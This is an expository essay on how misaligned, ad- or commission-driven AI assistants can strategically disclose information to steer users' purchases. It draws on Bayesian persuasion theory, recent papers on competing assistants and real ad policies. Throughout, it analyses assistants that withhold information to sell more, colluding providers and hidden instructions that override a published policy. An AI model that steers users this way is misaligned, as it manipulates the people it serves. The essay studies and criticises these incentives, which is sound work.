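Breaks and autoplay provide a more direct test of whether a user is conflicted or rational. A break lets the reflective self regain control, so a conflicted user will often leave at that point, while autoplay keeps her watching. Neither should matter much to a rational user. But a rational user who is exactly indifferent might leave at the slightest interruption, so voluntary breaks are better evidence, since a rational user has no reason to ask for them. The last item in a session also helps distinguish the two, because Hébert and Zhong's user leaves right after the post that settles her question, whereas the conflicted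 user leaves when a post fails to tempt her.

If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, Kleinberg and colleagues would suspect moreish content. Hébert and Zhong's platform knows its users' preferences perfectly, so it wouldn't drive them away by accident. If it charged a subscription instead of selling advertisements, it would answer users sooner, because it would no longer earn money by keeping them waiting. Kleinberg and colleagues' platform already wants to please its users, so under a subscription it would make the same mistakes for as long as it judged its content by session length.

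## One misaligned assistant: how much its user can still gain

Chat assistants now earn money from both subscriptions and ads. OpenAI put the first ads into ChatGPT in February 2026, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns there by October, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI tells advertisers in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that people come to ChatGPT to set criteria, compare alternatives and move toward a decision. Most campaigns now bid by the click or for a particular outcome, which makes OpenAI's advertising revenue more like the shoe company's commission.

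OpenAI says that it labels ads, keeps them separate from the answers, and does not let them influence what ChatGPT tells people. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in January not to accept money to influence an answer. He had earlier called letting advertisers pay for a higher rank "catastrophic", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. If OpenAI keeps Altman's promise, only the ads and the Sponsored Agents have a commercial objective. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which are agents sponsored by a business that users can chat with after clicking on an ad.

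The separation is harder to maintain when the assistant both makes the recommendation and handles the purchase. OpenAI's "dots" assistant suggests things without being asked and can pay for them once the user approves. OpenAI told the trade publication Digiday that it wants to get the unpaid experience right first, but it did not rule out ads (*OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*).

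Google already places ads "directly within or alongside" the answers in AI Mode, its conversational search, and labels them "Sponsored", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*. BusinessToday's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%* reports that Google also plans sponsored recommendations inside AI-generated answers. In March, Google showed no ads to people who had connected their own apps to AI Mode, but it has since begun testing ads for these users, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*.

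Anthropic sells subscriptions and keeps its assistant, Claude, free of ads. *Anthropic says Claude will stay ad-free, rejecting sponsored responses in AI chats* (Padmanabhan, 2026) relays the company's example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress, while one with ads might also consider whether it could sell her something. Anthropic adds that even ads beside the chat would push a company to maximize engagement, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic has a commercial reason to criticize a rival's business model, and MacRumors' *Anthropic Promises Claude Will Remain Ad-Free* (2026) notes that the company left open the possibility of changing its policy.

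These statements explain why a company might want its assistant's answers to favor a purchase. They are not evidence that any assistant's answers do.

### Many questions and one sender

In the worst case, an assistant's payoff depends only on how much its user buys. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much the user can still gain from its advice. In their model, the state is a string of n bits, and the user guesses every bit. Her payoff is the number of correct guesses, and the assistant's payoff is the number of times she guesses 1. The assistant sees the whole string and commits to a signaling policy, which the user knows.

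Each of n bits could record whether a particular product suits the user. Guessing 1 then means buying the product, and she is right if she buys a suitable product or declines an unsuitable one. With a single bit, the problem is the same as the prosecutor and judge example, with the same threshold of one half.

With several bits, one message can change her beliefs about all the products at once, which limits what the assistant can achieve. Yachbes and Tardos compare the bits to separate people who all see the same public message, like Ann and Ben with the jacket.

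Let pᵢ be the probability that bit i is 1. Without a message, the user guesses the likelier value of each bit, so she is right about bit i with probability max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ). Her expected number of correct guesses, R₀, is the sum of these probabilities over all n bits. It is at least n/2 because each probability is at least 1/2. Yachbes and Tardos compare R₀ with R_max, the most correct guesses she can expect under any policy that is optimal for the assistant.

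### Half the distance to full information

The bound on R_max starts from a tradeoff between the two payoffs. If a bit is 1, the user and the assistant together get 2 when she guesses 1 and nothing when she guesses 0. If the bit is 0, they get 1 between them whatever she guesses. Their joint payoff on a bit is therefore never more than 1 plus the bit's value. Adding up all the bits and taking averages gives

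R + S ≤ n + P,

where R is her expected payoff, S is the assistant's, and P is the average number of 1s in the string. The two sides are equal if she never misses a 1. Since n and P are fixed, a high S leaves little room for R. A ceiling on her payoff therefore requires a minimum for what the assistant can earn.

To find one, Yachbes and Tardos construct a simple policy. The assistant draws a second string at random from the prior and shows the user both strings, without revealing which is real. Each is equally likely to be the real one, because the two strings could just as easily have come up in the opposite roles. Suppose she sees 100 and 010. The first two bits each have a 50 percent chance of being 1 and the third is certainly 0, so she guesses 110. In general, she guesses 1 wherever at least one of the strings has a 1. For a bit with probability p, this happens with probability

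1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

On a single bit, full disclosure would lead her to guess 1 with probability p. By the prosecutor's formula, the highest probability any policy could achieve is min(1, 2p). The pair policy always achieves at least the midpoint of these two probabilities. For p = 0.3, it achieves 0.51, and the midpoint is 0.45. If M is the sum of min(1, 2pᵢ) over all bits, the assistant's best payoff is therefore at least (P + M)/2.

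Putting this minimum into the tradeoff gives R_max ≤ n + P − (P + M)/2. Since R₀ equals n + P − M, this simplifies to

R_max ≤ (n + R₀)/2.

With full information, the user would get all n bits right. A misaligned assistant can therefore take her at most halfway from what she would achieve alone to a perfect score. And because R₀ is at least n/2, n is at most 2R₀, so

R_max / R₀ ≤ 3/2.

This is an upper bound on her gain, and she may gain much less. The ratio can never be exactly 3/2, because that would require every bit to have a probability of one half. The user would then be indifferent about every product and, by the usual convention, would buy them all even if the assistant stayed silent. That is the best possible outcome for the assistant, so it could stay silent and she would learn nothing.

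### Unrelated products

Suppose the assistant advises on two products, each of which independently has a 30 percent chance of suiting the user. On her own, she declines both and averages 1.4 correct decisions out of two. Under the bound, the assistant's advice can raise that average to at most (2 + 1.4)/2 = 1.7.

The user gets none of that gain. The assistant applies the prosecutor's policy to each product separately. The prior is 0.3 here too, so users buy each product 60 times out of 100 and make the right decision about it 70 times, which is as often as they would without advice. The assistant sells 1.2 products per user, which equals M, so no policy could sell more. By the tradeoff, any policy that sells this many gives her at most 2 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 1.4 correct decisions. The pair policy would give her 1.58, but it sells only 1.02 products, so the assistant has no reason to use it.

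Yachbes and Tardos prove that the user gains nothing when the bits are independent, however many there are, and little when they are nearly independent. Suppose that each string is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be if the bits were independent with the same individual probabilities. Her gain is then at most ηn correct guesses, and the ratio is at most 1 + 2η. The assistant can treat the string as drawn from the independent distribution with probability 1 − η, and in that case use the prosecutor's policy for each bit. With ten products and η = 0.05, its advice adds at most half a correct decision.

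This condition is strict. If the true prior rules out even one combination of products that independence would allow, η must be 1, and the near-independent bound is then weaker than the general one.

### Related products

When the products are related, a user can gain because the assistant can't persuade her about one without telling her something about the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it advises 100 users on four products:

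| Which products suit the user | Users | Told to buy all four | Told that one of two products suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Only the fourth | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only one of the first three | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Each of the first three products suits half the users, and the fourth suits 40 percent. Without advice, users buy the first three and decline the fourth, making 2.1 correct decisions on average.

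To sell the fourth product, the assistant must make it seem more likely to suit some users, and therefore less likely to suit others. It tells 80 users to buy everything. They comply because the fourth product suits exactly half of them and each of the others suits slightly more than half. The remaining 20 learn that the fourth product doesn't suit them, which reveals that exactly one of the first three does. For each of these users, the probabilities that those three products are suitable add up to 100 percent, so at most two can be as high as 50 percent. The assistant recommends two products to each user, one of which is suitable, and the user buys both.

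Average sales rise to 3.6, and correct decisions rise to 2.3. No policy can sell more, because the number of products a user buys is at most 2 plus four times her probability that the fourth one suits her, and that probability must average 0.4. The assistant earns more here by informing its users, and they gain too, though they still make far fewer than 4 correct decisions.

Yachbes and Tardos give a six-bit example with a larger gain. Only six of the 64 possible strings can occur. Five of the bits are 1 with probability one half, and the third is 1 with probability 0.4. Each message narrows the possibilities to two equally likely strings:

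| Strings still possible | Share of cases | User's guess | Guesses of 1 | Correct guesses on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100101 or 100110 | 20% | 100111 | 4 | 5 |
| 001000 or 010111 | 40% | 011111 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 100011 or 111000 | 20% | 111011 | 5 | 4 |
| 010111 or 111000 | 20% | 111111 | 6 | 3.5 |

The user averages 3.9 correct guesses, compared with 3.1 on her own, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. Under this policy the assistant averages 5 guesses of 1, which Yachbes and Tardos prove is the maximum. Any general ceiling on the ratio must therefore be above 5/4. Yachbes and Tardos leave open where the true limit lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

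However, the assistant would do just as well by sending no message. The user would then guess 1 on the five evenly balanced bits and 0 on the third, which also makes 5 guesses of 1. The assistant is therefore indifferent between a policy that gives the user 3.9 and one that leaves her at 3.1. R_max is calculated with such ties resolved in her favor, but a real company might not resolve them that way.

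### Unharmed compared with what?

Like the judge, a user who updates correctly never does worse on average than she would with her prior alone, so the ratio of her payoff to R₀ is at least 1. This bound may not hold for real people, who don't always update correctly.

Whether the assistant has harmed its user depends on the comparison. The user with two unrelated products makes 1.4 correct decisions on average with or without its advice, so she has lost nothing compared with having no information. An aligned assistant would have told her everything it knew, and she would have been right both times, so she has lost 0.6 of a correct decision compared with having full information. The general bound is less reassuring by this second standard, because it implies that a misaligned assistant always deprives its user of at least half of what an aligned one would have added.

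Yachbes and Tardos measure the user's gain relative to having no information, which requires no view about what an assistant owes her. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same comparison to judge harm to receivers. It is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to consult the assistant, provided that she would otherwise rely on her prior. But she might instead have read independent reviews and been right about 1.8 of the two products on average. If the assistant replaces those reviews, she makes 0.4 fewer correct decisions on average, and this loss does not count as harm in the model. An assistant that makes suggestions before she starts looking seems especially likely to replace the reviews.

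The argument for the higher standard is that assistants are supposed to help their users. Yachbes and Tardos report that Collina and colleagues, who study competition between misaligned assistants, compare the user's payoff with what "a perfectly aligned agent" would give her. The companies' stated aims support the same comparison. OpenAI promises answers optimized for what is most helpful to users, and Anthropic wants Claude to act "unambiguously in our users' interests". An assistant that left its user no better off would fall short of both aims, even if it always followed its announced policy.

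Neither benchmark shows whether the assistant manipulates the user. If manipulation requires misleading someone about the facts on average, the assistant doesn't manipulate her, because her beliefs are correctly calibrated. If choosing what a person learns in order to sell her more is enough, the assistant manipulates both the user who gains nothing and the one with four related products, who gains a little. A measure of welfare alone can't detect manipulation in this second sense. MacRumors quotes Anthropic's worry about an assistant "subtly steering the conversation towards something monetizable", which fits the second sense too.

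### Changing the assistant's payoff

In Bayesian persuasion, a sender whose payoff is convex in the receiver's beliefs discloses everything. An economist new to AI alignment suggested in an online discussion that the model might therefore also help people learn from AI systems that are good at persuasion. The replies raised three objections.

The first objection was that someone has to list the possible states of the world in advance, which is impossible in most real situations. But the list only needs to cover facts relevant to the question. For a question about Apple's share price, it could include how many iPhones the company sold last quarter. The objection is still serious for open-ended conversations, in which an assistant may bring up something its user had never considered and so has no prior for. It matters less for a purchase with a few known criteria. The bound of Yachbes and Tardos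 also requires less than a full prior, because it depends only on n and R₀. For twenty products, one needs twenty probabilities instead of one for each of about a million combinations.

The second objection is that the model treats the AI's payoff as given, when developers can choose it. They could impose a heavy penalty whenever the AI withheld the state. This is a good solution for a developer who wants full disclosure, but a company that earns commissions may not want it. In that case, the payoff in the model is the company's, and the AI carries out the company's policy.

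The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose the assistant earns 1 for each sale and a bonus of w for each correct decision by the user. If w is above 1, the tradeoff between R and S implies that full disclosure is its best policy. If w is below 1 and the products are unrelated, the bonus doesn't change its best policy. A developer also has to find out which decisions were correct, which may be difficult if the assistant knows more than anyone who checks its work.

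The last objection is correct that Bayesian persuasion takes commitment for granted, and so assumes away the harder problem of getting an AI to report the state truthfully. But truthfulness wouldn't be enough to protect the user. The assistant with two unrelated products follows its announced policy exactly, and its user is still no better off than if she had never asked.

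## Several competing assistants, none of them aligned

A single misaligned assistant closes at most half the gap between what its user could achieve alone and what she could achieve with full information. She may do much better if she also consults a rival assistant with a different bias. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that competition can give her nearly everything a perfectly aligned assistant would, even if every available assistant is badly misaligned. Its main example is a doctor who consults AI models about treatments. Each model prefers better treatments but also drugs from the company that built or sponsors it.

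### Biases that cancel out

In an invented example, drug A is right for 60 patients out of 100 and drug B is right for the other 40, but only the assistants can tell which patients need which drug. The doctor gets 1 for each patient who receives the right drug and 0 otherwise. Each drug's maker gets the same payoff as the doctor, plus 2 whenever she prescribes its drug. This bonus is large enough that each company wants her to prescribe its own drug even to patients who need the other one.

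Neither assistant would help her if it were the only one. A's assistant would stay silent, because with only her prior to go on she already prescribes A to everyone and is right for 60 patients. B's assistant would use the prosecutor's policy and recommend B for the 40 patients who need it and for 40 who don't, so she would again be right for 60.

The average of the two companies' payoffs, however, is the doctor's own payoff plus 1, because exactly one company gets its bonus for each patient. Collina and colleagues require something similar of the whole market. Some weighted average of the providers' payoffs must come close to the user's, where a *provider* is a company that deploys an assistant. In symbols, there must be weights wᵢ ≥ 0 that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

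|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and state y. Here Uᵢ is the payoff of provider i, u is the user's payoff, and ε is the largest remaining error. The set of all such weighted averages is the *convex hull* of the providers' payoffs, so the condition says that the user's payoff is, up to a constant, within ε of the hull. Nobody needs to know the weights. In the example they are one half each, c is −1 and ε is 0. If the maker of B had no assistant on the market, nothing would cancel A's bias.

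### Why some provider would always rather disclose

Each provider first commits to a *conversation rule*, which sets the probability of every possible reply, given the assistant's information and what the user has written so far. Collina and colleagues treat the fixed weights of a deployed model as this commitment. The user knows these rules and decides how to question the assistants and how to act on their answers. She may have her own information, such as the results of a physical examination. She can also show one assistant's answer to the others and ask for criticism.

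The first result applies if an aligned assistant could teach her enough to choose her best action. Her payoff in every Nash equilibrium is within 2ε of what she would get with that assistant. A Nash equilibrium here is a set of rules, one per provider, from which no provider can gain by changing only its own.

The doctor's case shows why. In some equilibrium, let r be the share of patients who get the right drug and q the share who get A. Either company could switch to full disclosure, after which the doctor would always be right and would prescribe A to 60 percent of patients. Since neither company gains by switching,

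r + 2q ≥ 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2 for the maker of A, and

r + 2(1 − q) ≥ 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 for the maker of B.

Adding the two inequalities gives 2r + 2 ≥ 4, so r must be 1. If the doctor were ever wrong, at least one company would do better by telling her everything.

The general proof takes the weighted average of these inequalities over all providers. It then substitutes the user's payoff for the average payoff once on each side, introducing an error of up to ε each time. This works only if a switch to full disclosure leads to the same outcome whichever provider makes it, which holds here because a user who has learned her best action takes it regardless of who informed her. An equilibrium also exists whenever full disclosure is possible, because if two providers disclose everything, neither can change the outcome alone.

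### A user who responds with noise

An assistant may only be able to bring the user close to the right estimate of each action's payoff. If she always takes the action that looks best, a tiny difference in her estimates could change her choice, so the outcome could depend on which provider informed her. For their second result, Collina and colleagues therefore let her choose with some noise, using the same Boltzmann rule that described the error-prone person choosing a command setting. A small change in her estimates then shifts the probability of each choice only slightly. She also reports her current estimates honestly in every round. One can read this behavior as that of an imperfectly rational user, or as a habit that a rational user adopts to get better advice.

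The result also requires her information and the assistants' to be *substitutes*, meaning roughly that her own information helps her less once she has theirs. Her payoff then falls short of what she could achieve with everyone's information by at most 2ε plus an estimation error plus log(m)/λ, where m is the number of actions and a higher λ means fewer mistakes. A higher λ shrinks the last term but magnifies the estimation error, because her choices become more sensitive to small differences.

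The bound on the estimation error falls very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, it guarantees an error below 0.1 only after more than 10¹⁷ rounds. The error in actual conversations may be far smaller than this worst case, but the bound gives no useful guarantee for a chat of ordinary length.

### Choosing a single assistant

In the third version of the game, the user works out how well she would do with each assistant alone and uses only the best, as a hospital might test several assistants before signing a contract with one. Collina and colleagues prove that she again gets within 2ε of what an aligned assistant would give her, this time without assumptions about how much such an assistant could teach her or how her information relates to the assistants'. If she were doing worse than this, any provider could win her over by adopting the rule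 an aligned assistant would use. The outcome would be the same whichever provider did so, and the rest of the proof is as before.

In the doctor's case, the two companies compete by taking turns offering advice that makes her right more often. Suppose she starts with A's silent assistant and is right 60 times. The maker of B can offer to recommend B to only 38 of the patients who need A, instead of 40, which would make her right 62 times. She switches, and prescriptions of B rise from 0 to 78. The maker of A can respond with a policy that makes her right 64 times, and the competition continues until one assistant tells her everything. After each switch, the company she left wants to win her back because it cares what she prescribes even when she uses the rival's assistant.

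### Consulting several sources is not enough

Asking every assistant and combining the answers can fail even when their biases cancel, as Collina and colleagues show with a courtroom example. Of 300 defendants, 200 are guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 for convicting a guilty defendant, 1 for convicting an innocent one and nothing for an acquittal. The defense attorney gets 2 for acquitting an innocent defendant, 1 for acquitting a guilty one and nothing for a conviction. The two lawyers' payoffs always add up to the judge's, so their biases cancel exactly.

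Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone at the prior. The defense attorney arranges an investigation that returns "innocent" for all 100 innocent defendants and for 100 of the guilty. The judge then sees even odds of guilt for each of these 200, and in this example she acquits at even odds. Although she listens to both lawyers, she is right in only 200 of the 300 cases, no more often than if she had convicted everyone without evidence.

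A prosecutor who took the defense into account would reveal something. If he cleared one of the 100 innocent defendants, the group that the judge was undecided about would contain 100 guilty and 99 innocent people. She would convict them all, and convictions would rise from 100 to 299. The defense attorney would then gain by revealing a little more, and by the first result the two can reach an equilibrium only where the judge is always right. So the benefit comes from each provider's response to what the others reveal. A user who consults three chatbots gains much less if each company designed its chatbot as though it were her only source.

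### Testing whether the hull contains a good match

Most of the paper's experiments test whether a mixture of models can match a person's preferences much better than any single model does. In the first, Collina and colleagues used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. They prompted a language model to judge like an everyday person with common sense and score each scenario from 0 to 100, then used its scores as the user's payoff. Another model rephrased the prompt in 100 ways, and each version scored the same scenarios as a separate "misaligned" assistant. They then looked for the weighted combination of assistants that best predicted the user's scores on scenarios they had held back.

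With all 100 assistants, the best combination had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single assistant's. On the MovieLens dataset, where real viewers' average ratings served as the user's payoff, the error was about 75 percent lower. A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single assistant, so the weights matter. The pattern also held when the prompts described six quite different characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films, with each description rephrased many times.

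The third dataset, OpinionQA, pairs the answers of Americans in Pew surveys with those of nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen respondents on each of four surveys, the best combination of models again predicted a person's answers better than any single model, and larger combinations generally had lower error.

These results make the condition more plausible, but they don't show that it holds for companies that sell advice. The experiments found a lower average error, but ε is the largest error over all actions and states. The average can only understate that worst case, as Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, a follow-up by four of the five researchers. In the ETHICS test, the "user" was itself a language model, and in the main version the assistants ran on that same model with near-copies of its prompt.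 More importantly, the experiments measure the opinions that models express, whereas the theorems concern what providers want users to do, which may depend on facts the experiments don't measure, such as whether a provider earns a commission on the films its chatbot recommends.

Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in which the user picks one assistant, with up to six providers, a single message and a small table of payoffs. One table used MovieLens data, with each provider caring only about the tastes of one genre's fans. They computed both the worst equilibrium for the user and the one providers reached by taking turns to make profitable changes. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, though it sometimes equaled it, and in most cases much of the improvement came from adding a second provider. The simulations tested the theorem with programs that calculate their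 best replies, so they give no evidence about how deployed assistants, or the companies behind them, respond to each other.

### What earlier work on several senders found

Economists had already asked whether competing persuaders leave their audience better informed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that competition can leave the audience better or worse informed. They identify a condition on the signals available to the senders under which equilibrium is never less informative than collusion, whatever the senders' preferences. Roughly, each sender must be able to add any information to what the others reveal. But colluding senders may reveal little, so this guarantee is weaker than that of Collina and colleagues, who get close to full information by restricting the senders' preferences.

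Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study senders with exactly opposed interests, such as lobbyists for and against a climate bill who each commission an independent report to persuade a politician. Each sender can secure their full-disclosure payoff by disclosing everything, and because the payoffs always sum to zero, no sender can get more than this in equilibrium. If the politician remained uncertain, one of the lobbyists could usually gain by commissioning a report that sometimes came close to settling the question. Every equilibrium therefore reveals the state, provided the senders' payoffs are "globally nonlinear", which roughly means that for any two states, some sender cares how much the receiver learns about which of them is true.

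Collina and colleagues object that this condition fails whenever there are more states than actions. This matters less than it seems to, because Ravindran and Cui also show that a receiver with finitely many actions almost always learns enough to choose the best one. The bigger difference is that the doctor's two companies both want patients to recover, and only their bonuses conflict.

Gradwohl and colleagues (2022) studied a receiver who picks one sender, as in the third version of the game. According to Collina and colleagues, Gradwohl's group also found that competition can force full disclosure, but for a different reason. In the group's model, the senders are uncertain about each other's preferences, and each has some chance of being perfectly aligned with the receiver. The convex-hull condition doesn't require either of these assumptions.

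In all these models, every sender can reveal the whole state, but in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020), each sender can disclose only the quality of his own proposal. More competitors then lead to more disclosure, but full disclosure arises only in the limit of infinitely many. The follow-up by Collina and colleagues allows assistants to have different information, but its guarantee then covers only what an aligned assistant could do for the user with the information that the relevant providers have in common. That might be very little if each drug maker knew only its own trial results.

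Providers might also fail to find an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos report that Hossain and colleagues (2024) proved that, with several senders, it is computationally hard in general for one sender to find even his best reply, and that finding an equilibrium is also hard. Collina and colleagues accept that their analysis is highly stylized in this respect. Their analysis also requires the user to draw the right conclusions from everything the assistants tell her.

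### The comparison with AI debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue about a claim and a person pick the winner. Each system is rewarded only for winning, so the game is zero-sum. They hoped honesty would be the best strategy, because refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Collina and colleagues see their work as extending this idea to many assistants that may share some goals. The assistants' providers care about what the user does afterward, not about winning itself, and she may have many possible actions instead of a choice between two debaters.

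The two approaches also address different problems. In a debate, the developer sets the debaters' payoffs by rewarding the winner, but the judge may be unable to check long arguments. Later work therefore studies which questions an honest debater can win before a judge with limited capacity. Collina and colleagues assume a user who reasons perfectly, and focus on companies whose payoffs nobody can set for them.

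### A bias that every provider shares

A weighted average cannot cancel a bias that all providers share. Suppose two shoe assistants both earn 1 whenever the user buys, no matter which of them advised her. Each offers the policy that sells 80 pairs to 100 users and leaves them with no net gain. If one switched to full disclosure, it would win all the users, but total sales would drop to 40, halving its own payoff. Neither switches, and adding more assistants with the same incentives doesn't change the outcome.

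The outcome is different if each assistant earns a commission only on its own sales. An assistant that sold 79 pairs by giving slightly better advice would take every user from a rival that sold 80. The rival would then improve its own advice, and this would continue until both disclosed everything. The model of Collina and colleagues leaves out this motive to win users, because a provider's payoff depends only on the state and the user's action. Shared biases are therefore most worrying when providers benefit no matter which of them persuades the user. For example, AI companies might all want voters to oppose a tax on data centers.

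Collina and colleagues suggest that misalignment might instead come from independent errors in training, which would cancel out across many models. They prove that this cancellation works if each model's payoff equals the user's on average. But with ten actions and ten states, their formula requires 415 models to guarantee an ε of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with 95 percent probability. With five models, it guarantees only about 0.91, which is too weak to be useful. If the models learned from the same data, their errors would also be correlated, and adding more models would not reduce the part they share.

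The survey data contain slight evidence of such a common gap. In the follow-up, mixtures of models consistently fitted some groups worse than others. Among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were the hardest to match.

### Providers that collude

In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its strategy alone, but several might gain by changing theirs together. Neither paper analyzes collusion, but the doctor's example shows what would make it harmful. Without payments between them, the two drug makers can't agree on anything that both prefer to full disclosure, because their average payoff rises and falls with the doctor's.

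With payments they sometimes can. Suppose the maker of A gets a bonus of 5 per prescription instead of 2. The condition still holds, with weights of 2/7 and 5/7, so competition still leads to full disclosure. But if both assistants stay silent, the doctor prescribes A to everyone. Compared with full disclosure, the maker of A gains 1.6 per patient and the maker of B loses 1.2. If the maker of A paid the maker of B 1.4 per patient, both would be better off, but the doctor would again be right 60 times out of 100. A merger would have the same effect. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP (2026)* argues that AI will make collusion easier for firms in general, because working out how to sustain it will take less effort.

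### Assistants that nobody can evaluate

Full disclosure attracts the doctor only if she can tell that it is better. If she never learned which patients had received the right drug, a company that improved its advice might not win her over, and both assistants could remain as uninformative as before. If she switches only when a rival's advice is better by more than some amount d, the proof for the selection game still works, but it guarantees only that her shortfall is at most the larger of 2ε and d. In the doctor's example, d would have to be below 0.4 for competition to guarantee that she gets more patients right than the 60 she gets right unaided.

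A hospital could probably detect much smaller differences with a drug that works within days, but a user may not learn for decades how advice about a pension or a career turned out. Collina and colleagues leave open how anyone could check that a market meets the convex-hull condition.

### Many users and one policy

The doctor stands for all users with the same payoff. In the follow-up, users want different things, and the outcome can depend on whether providers are allowed to treat them differently. Suppose two users can each pass or guess a number from 1 to 11 that both providers know. A correct guess is worth 1 and passing is worth 0.1, so a user without information passes. The first provider gets 1/3 if the first user guesses correctly and 2/3 if the second user passes. The second provider has the opposite preferences.

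If each provider must use one policy for everyone, as with a model that anybody can download, a provider that tells one user the number also tells the other. Disclosing it would give the provider 1/3 instead of the 2/3 it gets from silence, so both providers stay silent and each user gets 0.1 instead of 1. If the providers can personalize their assistants, the first one informs the first user, the second informs the second, and both users guess correctly. Collina and colleagues prove that personalization protects users whenever a version of the convex-hull condition holds for each user separately. Private messages allowed the jacket seller, as the only sender, to exploit Ann and Ben one at a time, but when senders compete, private messages let a rival offer each user better advice without offering it to everyone.

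## An assistant whose policy is not binding or not known

Competition protects a user only if each company fixes its assistant's conversation rule in advance and the user knows the rule. Almost all the results about a single sender need the same assumption, which Lin and colleagues call the "most controversial but reasonable" one in information design. Either condition can fail without the other, since a company may announce a rule and not follow it, or follow a rule that no user has seen.

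### What could bind an assistant

Kamenica notes that the justification for commitment varies widely between applications. A school can commit by publishing its grading policy. For AI models, Collina and colleagues point to the fixed weights of a deployed model, the numbers learned in training that set the probability of each reply. But the reply also depends on everything the model reads first, including instructions from the company that the user never sees. Adding one line that tells the model to favor a partner's shoes changes the signaling policy without changing the weights. The company can also replace the weights without telling anyone. Even if it published them, users would have to trust that the service runs those weights and adds no hidden instructions.

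The commitment can be temporary. Feng and colleagues concede that a platform might lack the power to commit, but suggest that it may keep one policy for several of a user's visits, which gives her a chance to learn it. They count such a period as one round of their model. This defense fails if the company updates the assistant faster than she can learn its policy.

Reputation could also bind a company that serves many users. Economists Best and Quigley study a long-lived sender whose messages affect a public record of his accuracy, and so whether later receivers believe him. Kamenica reports that they identify circumstances in which such a sender can use any signaling policy he likes. Suppose the shoe company serves 100 users a day, and everyone can see afterward how many pairs it recommended and how many of them suited the buyer. Its best policy sells 80 pairs a day. If it said "good match"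 to everybody for one day, it would sell 100 pairs, but if users ignored it from then on, it would never sell another. With a discount factor of δ per day, keeping to the policy pays if

80/(1 − δ) ≥ 100,

so δ must be at least 0.2. A company that had promised full disclosure would sell only 40 pairs a day, and would need a δ of at least 0.6. Reputation therefore supports the policy that is best for the company more easily than the one that is best for users.

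Private chats make such a record hard to build. Each user sees only her own conversations, and one unsuitable pair doesn't prove that the assistant departed from its announced policy, because that policy also recommends some unsuitable shoes. Lin and colleagues warn that if receivers can't pass on what they have learned, a sender can announce a respectable policy but use an exploitative one.

A law binds a company only as far as someone enforces it. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a count of 4,209 clinical trials whose results were legally due in 2018 and 2019. Sponsors reported only about 41 percent on time. OpenAI's promise that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers raises a similar problem, since someone would have to detect a breach before enforcing the promise. An auditor could compare a sample of recommendations with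 the facts, but would need to know that the tested assistant is the one users get.

### Sixty convictions or none

In the prosecutor's case, every conviction depends on commitment. If he could write any report he liked after learning the truth, he would do what the shoe company does without commitment and use whichever report led to a conviction for every defendant. The judge would then learn nothing from the report and acquit, so convictions would fall from 60 out of 100 to zero.

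The judge is no worse off, because the investigation that was best for the prosecutor did not benefit her. She would have lost a great deal only if he had been willing to commit to full disclosure.

Some senders gain nothing from commitment. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that, apart from coincidental payoffs, these are the senders with a best policy under commitment that gives each state a single message. They would send the same messages without commitment. The prosecutor's policy fails this test because it gives innocent defendants different reports at random. With two actions and many states, the sender gains nothing from commitment for about a quarter of all possible combinations of preferences.

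### A policy that binds some of the time

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study the cases between full commitment and none. In their model, a sender announces a policy, and with probability c the message comes from that policy. Otherwise the sender learns the state and sends any message he likes. The receiver knows c but can't tell whether a given message came from the policy. For an assistant, 1 − c could be the chance that a hidden instruction overrides the published policy.

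Suppose the prosecutor's official investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and, with probability x, for an innocent one. Whenever he is free to interfere, he reports "guilty". An innocent defendant therefore gets a "guilty" report with probability cx + (1 − c). The judge convicts only if such defendants don't outnumber the guilty ones:

0.7 × (cx + 1 − c) ≤ 0.3.

Solving for x gives

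x ≤ 1 − 4/(7c).

With c = 1, this is the familiar 3/7. As c falls, the prosecutor has to make the official investigation more honest to compensate for his own interference. At c = 4/7, x reaches zero and he has no more honesty to add. For 100 defendants, the numbers are:

| Chance that the policy binds | Innocent people reported by the official investigation | Innocent people reported through interference | Convictions |
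|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 14 | 60 |
| 4/7 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 35 | 0 |

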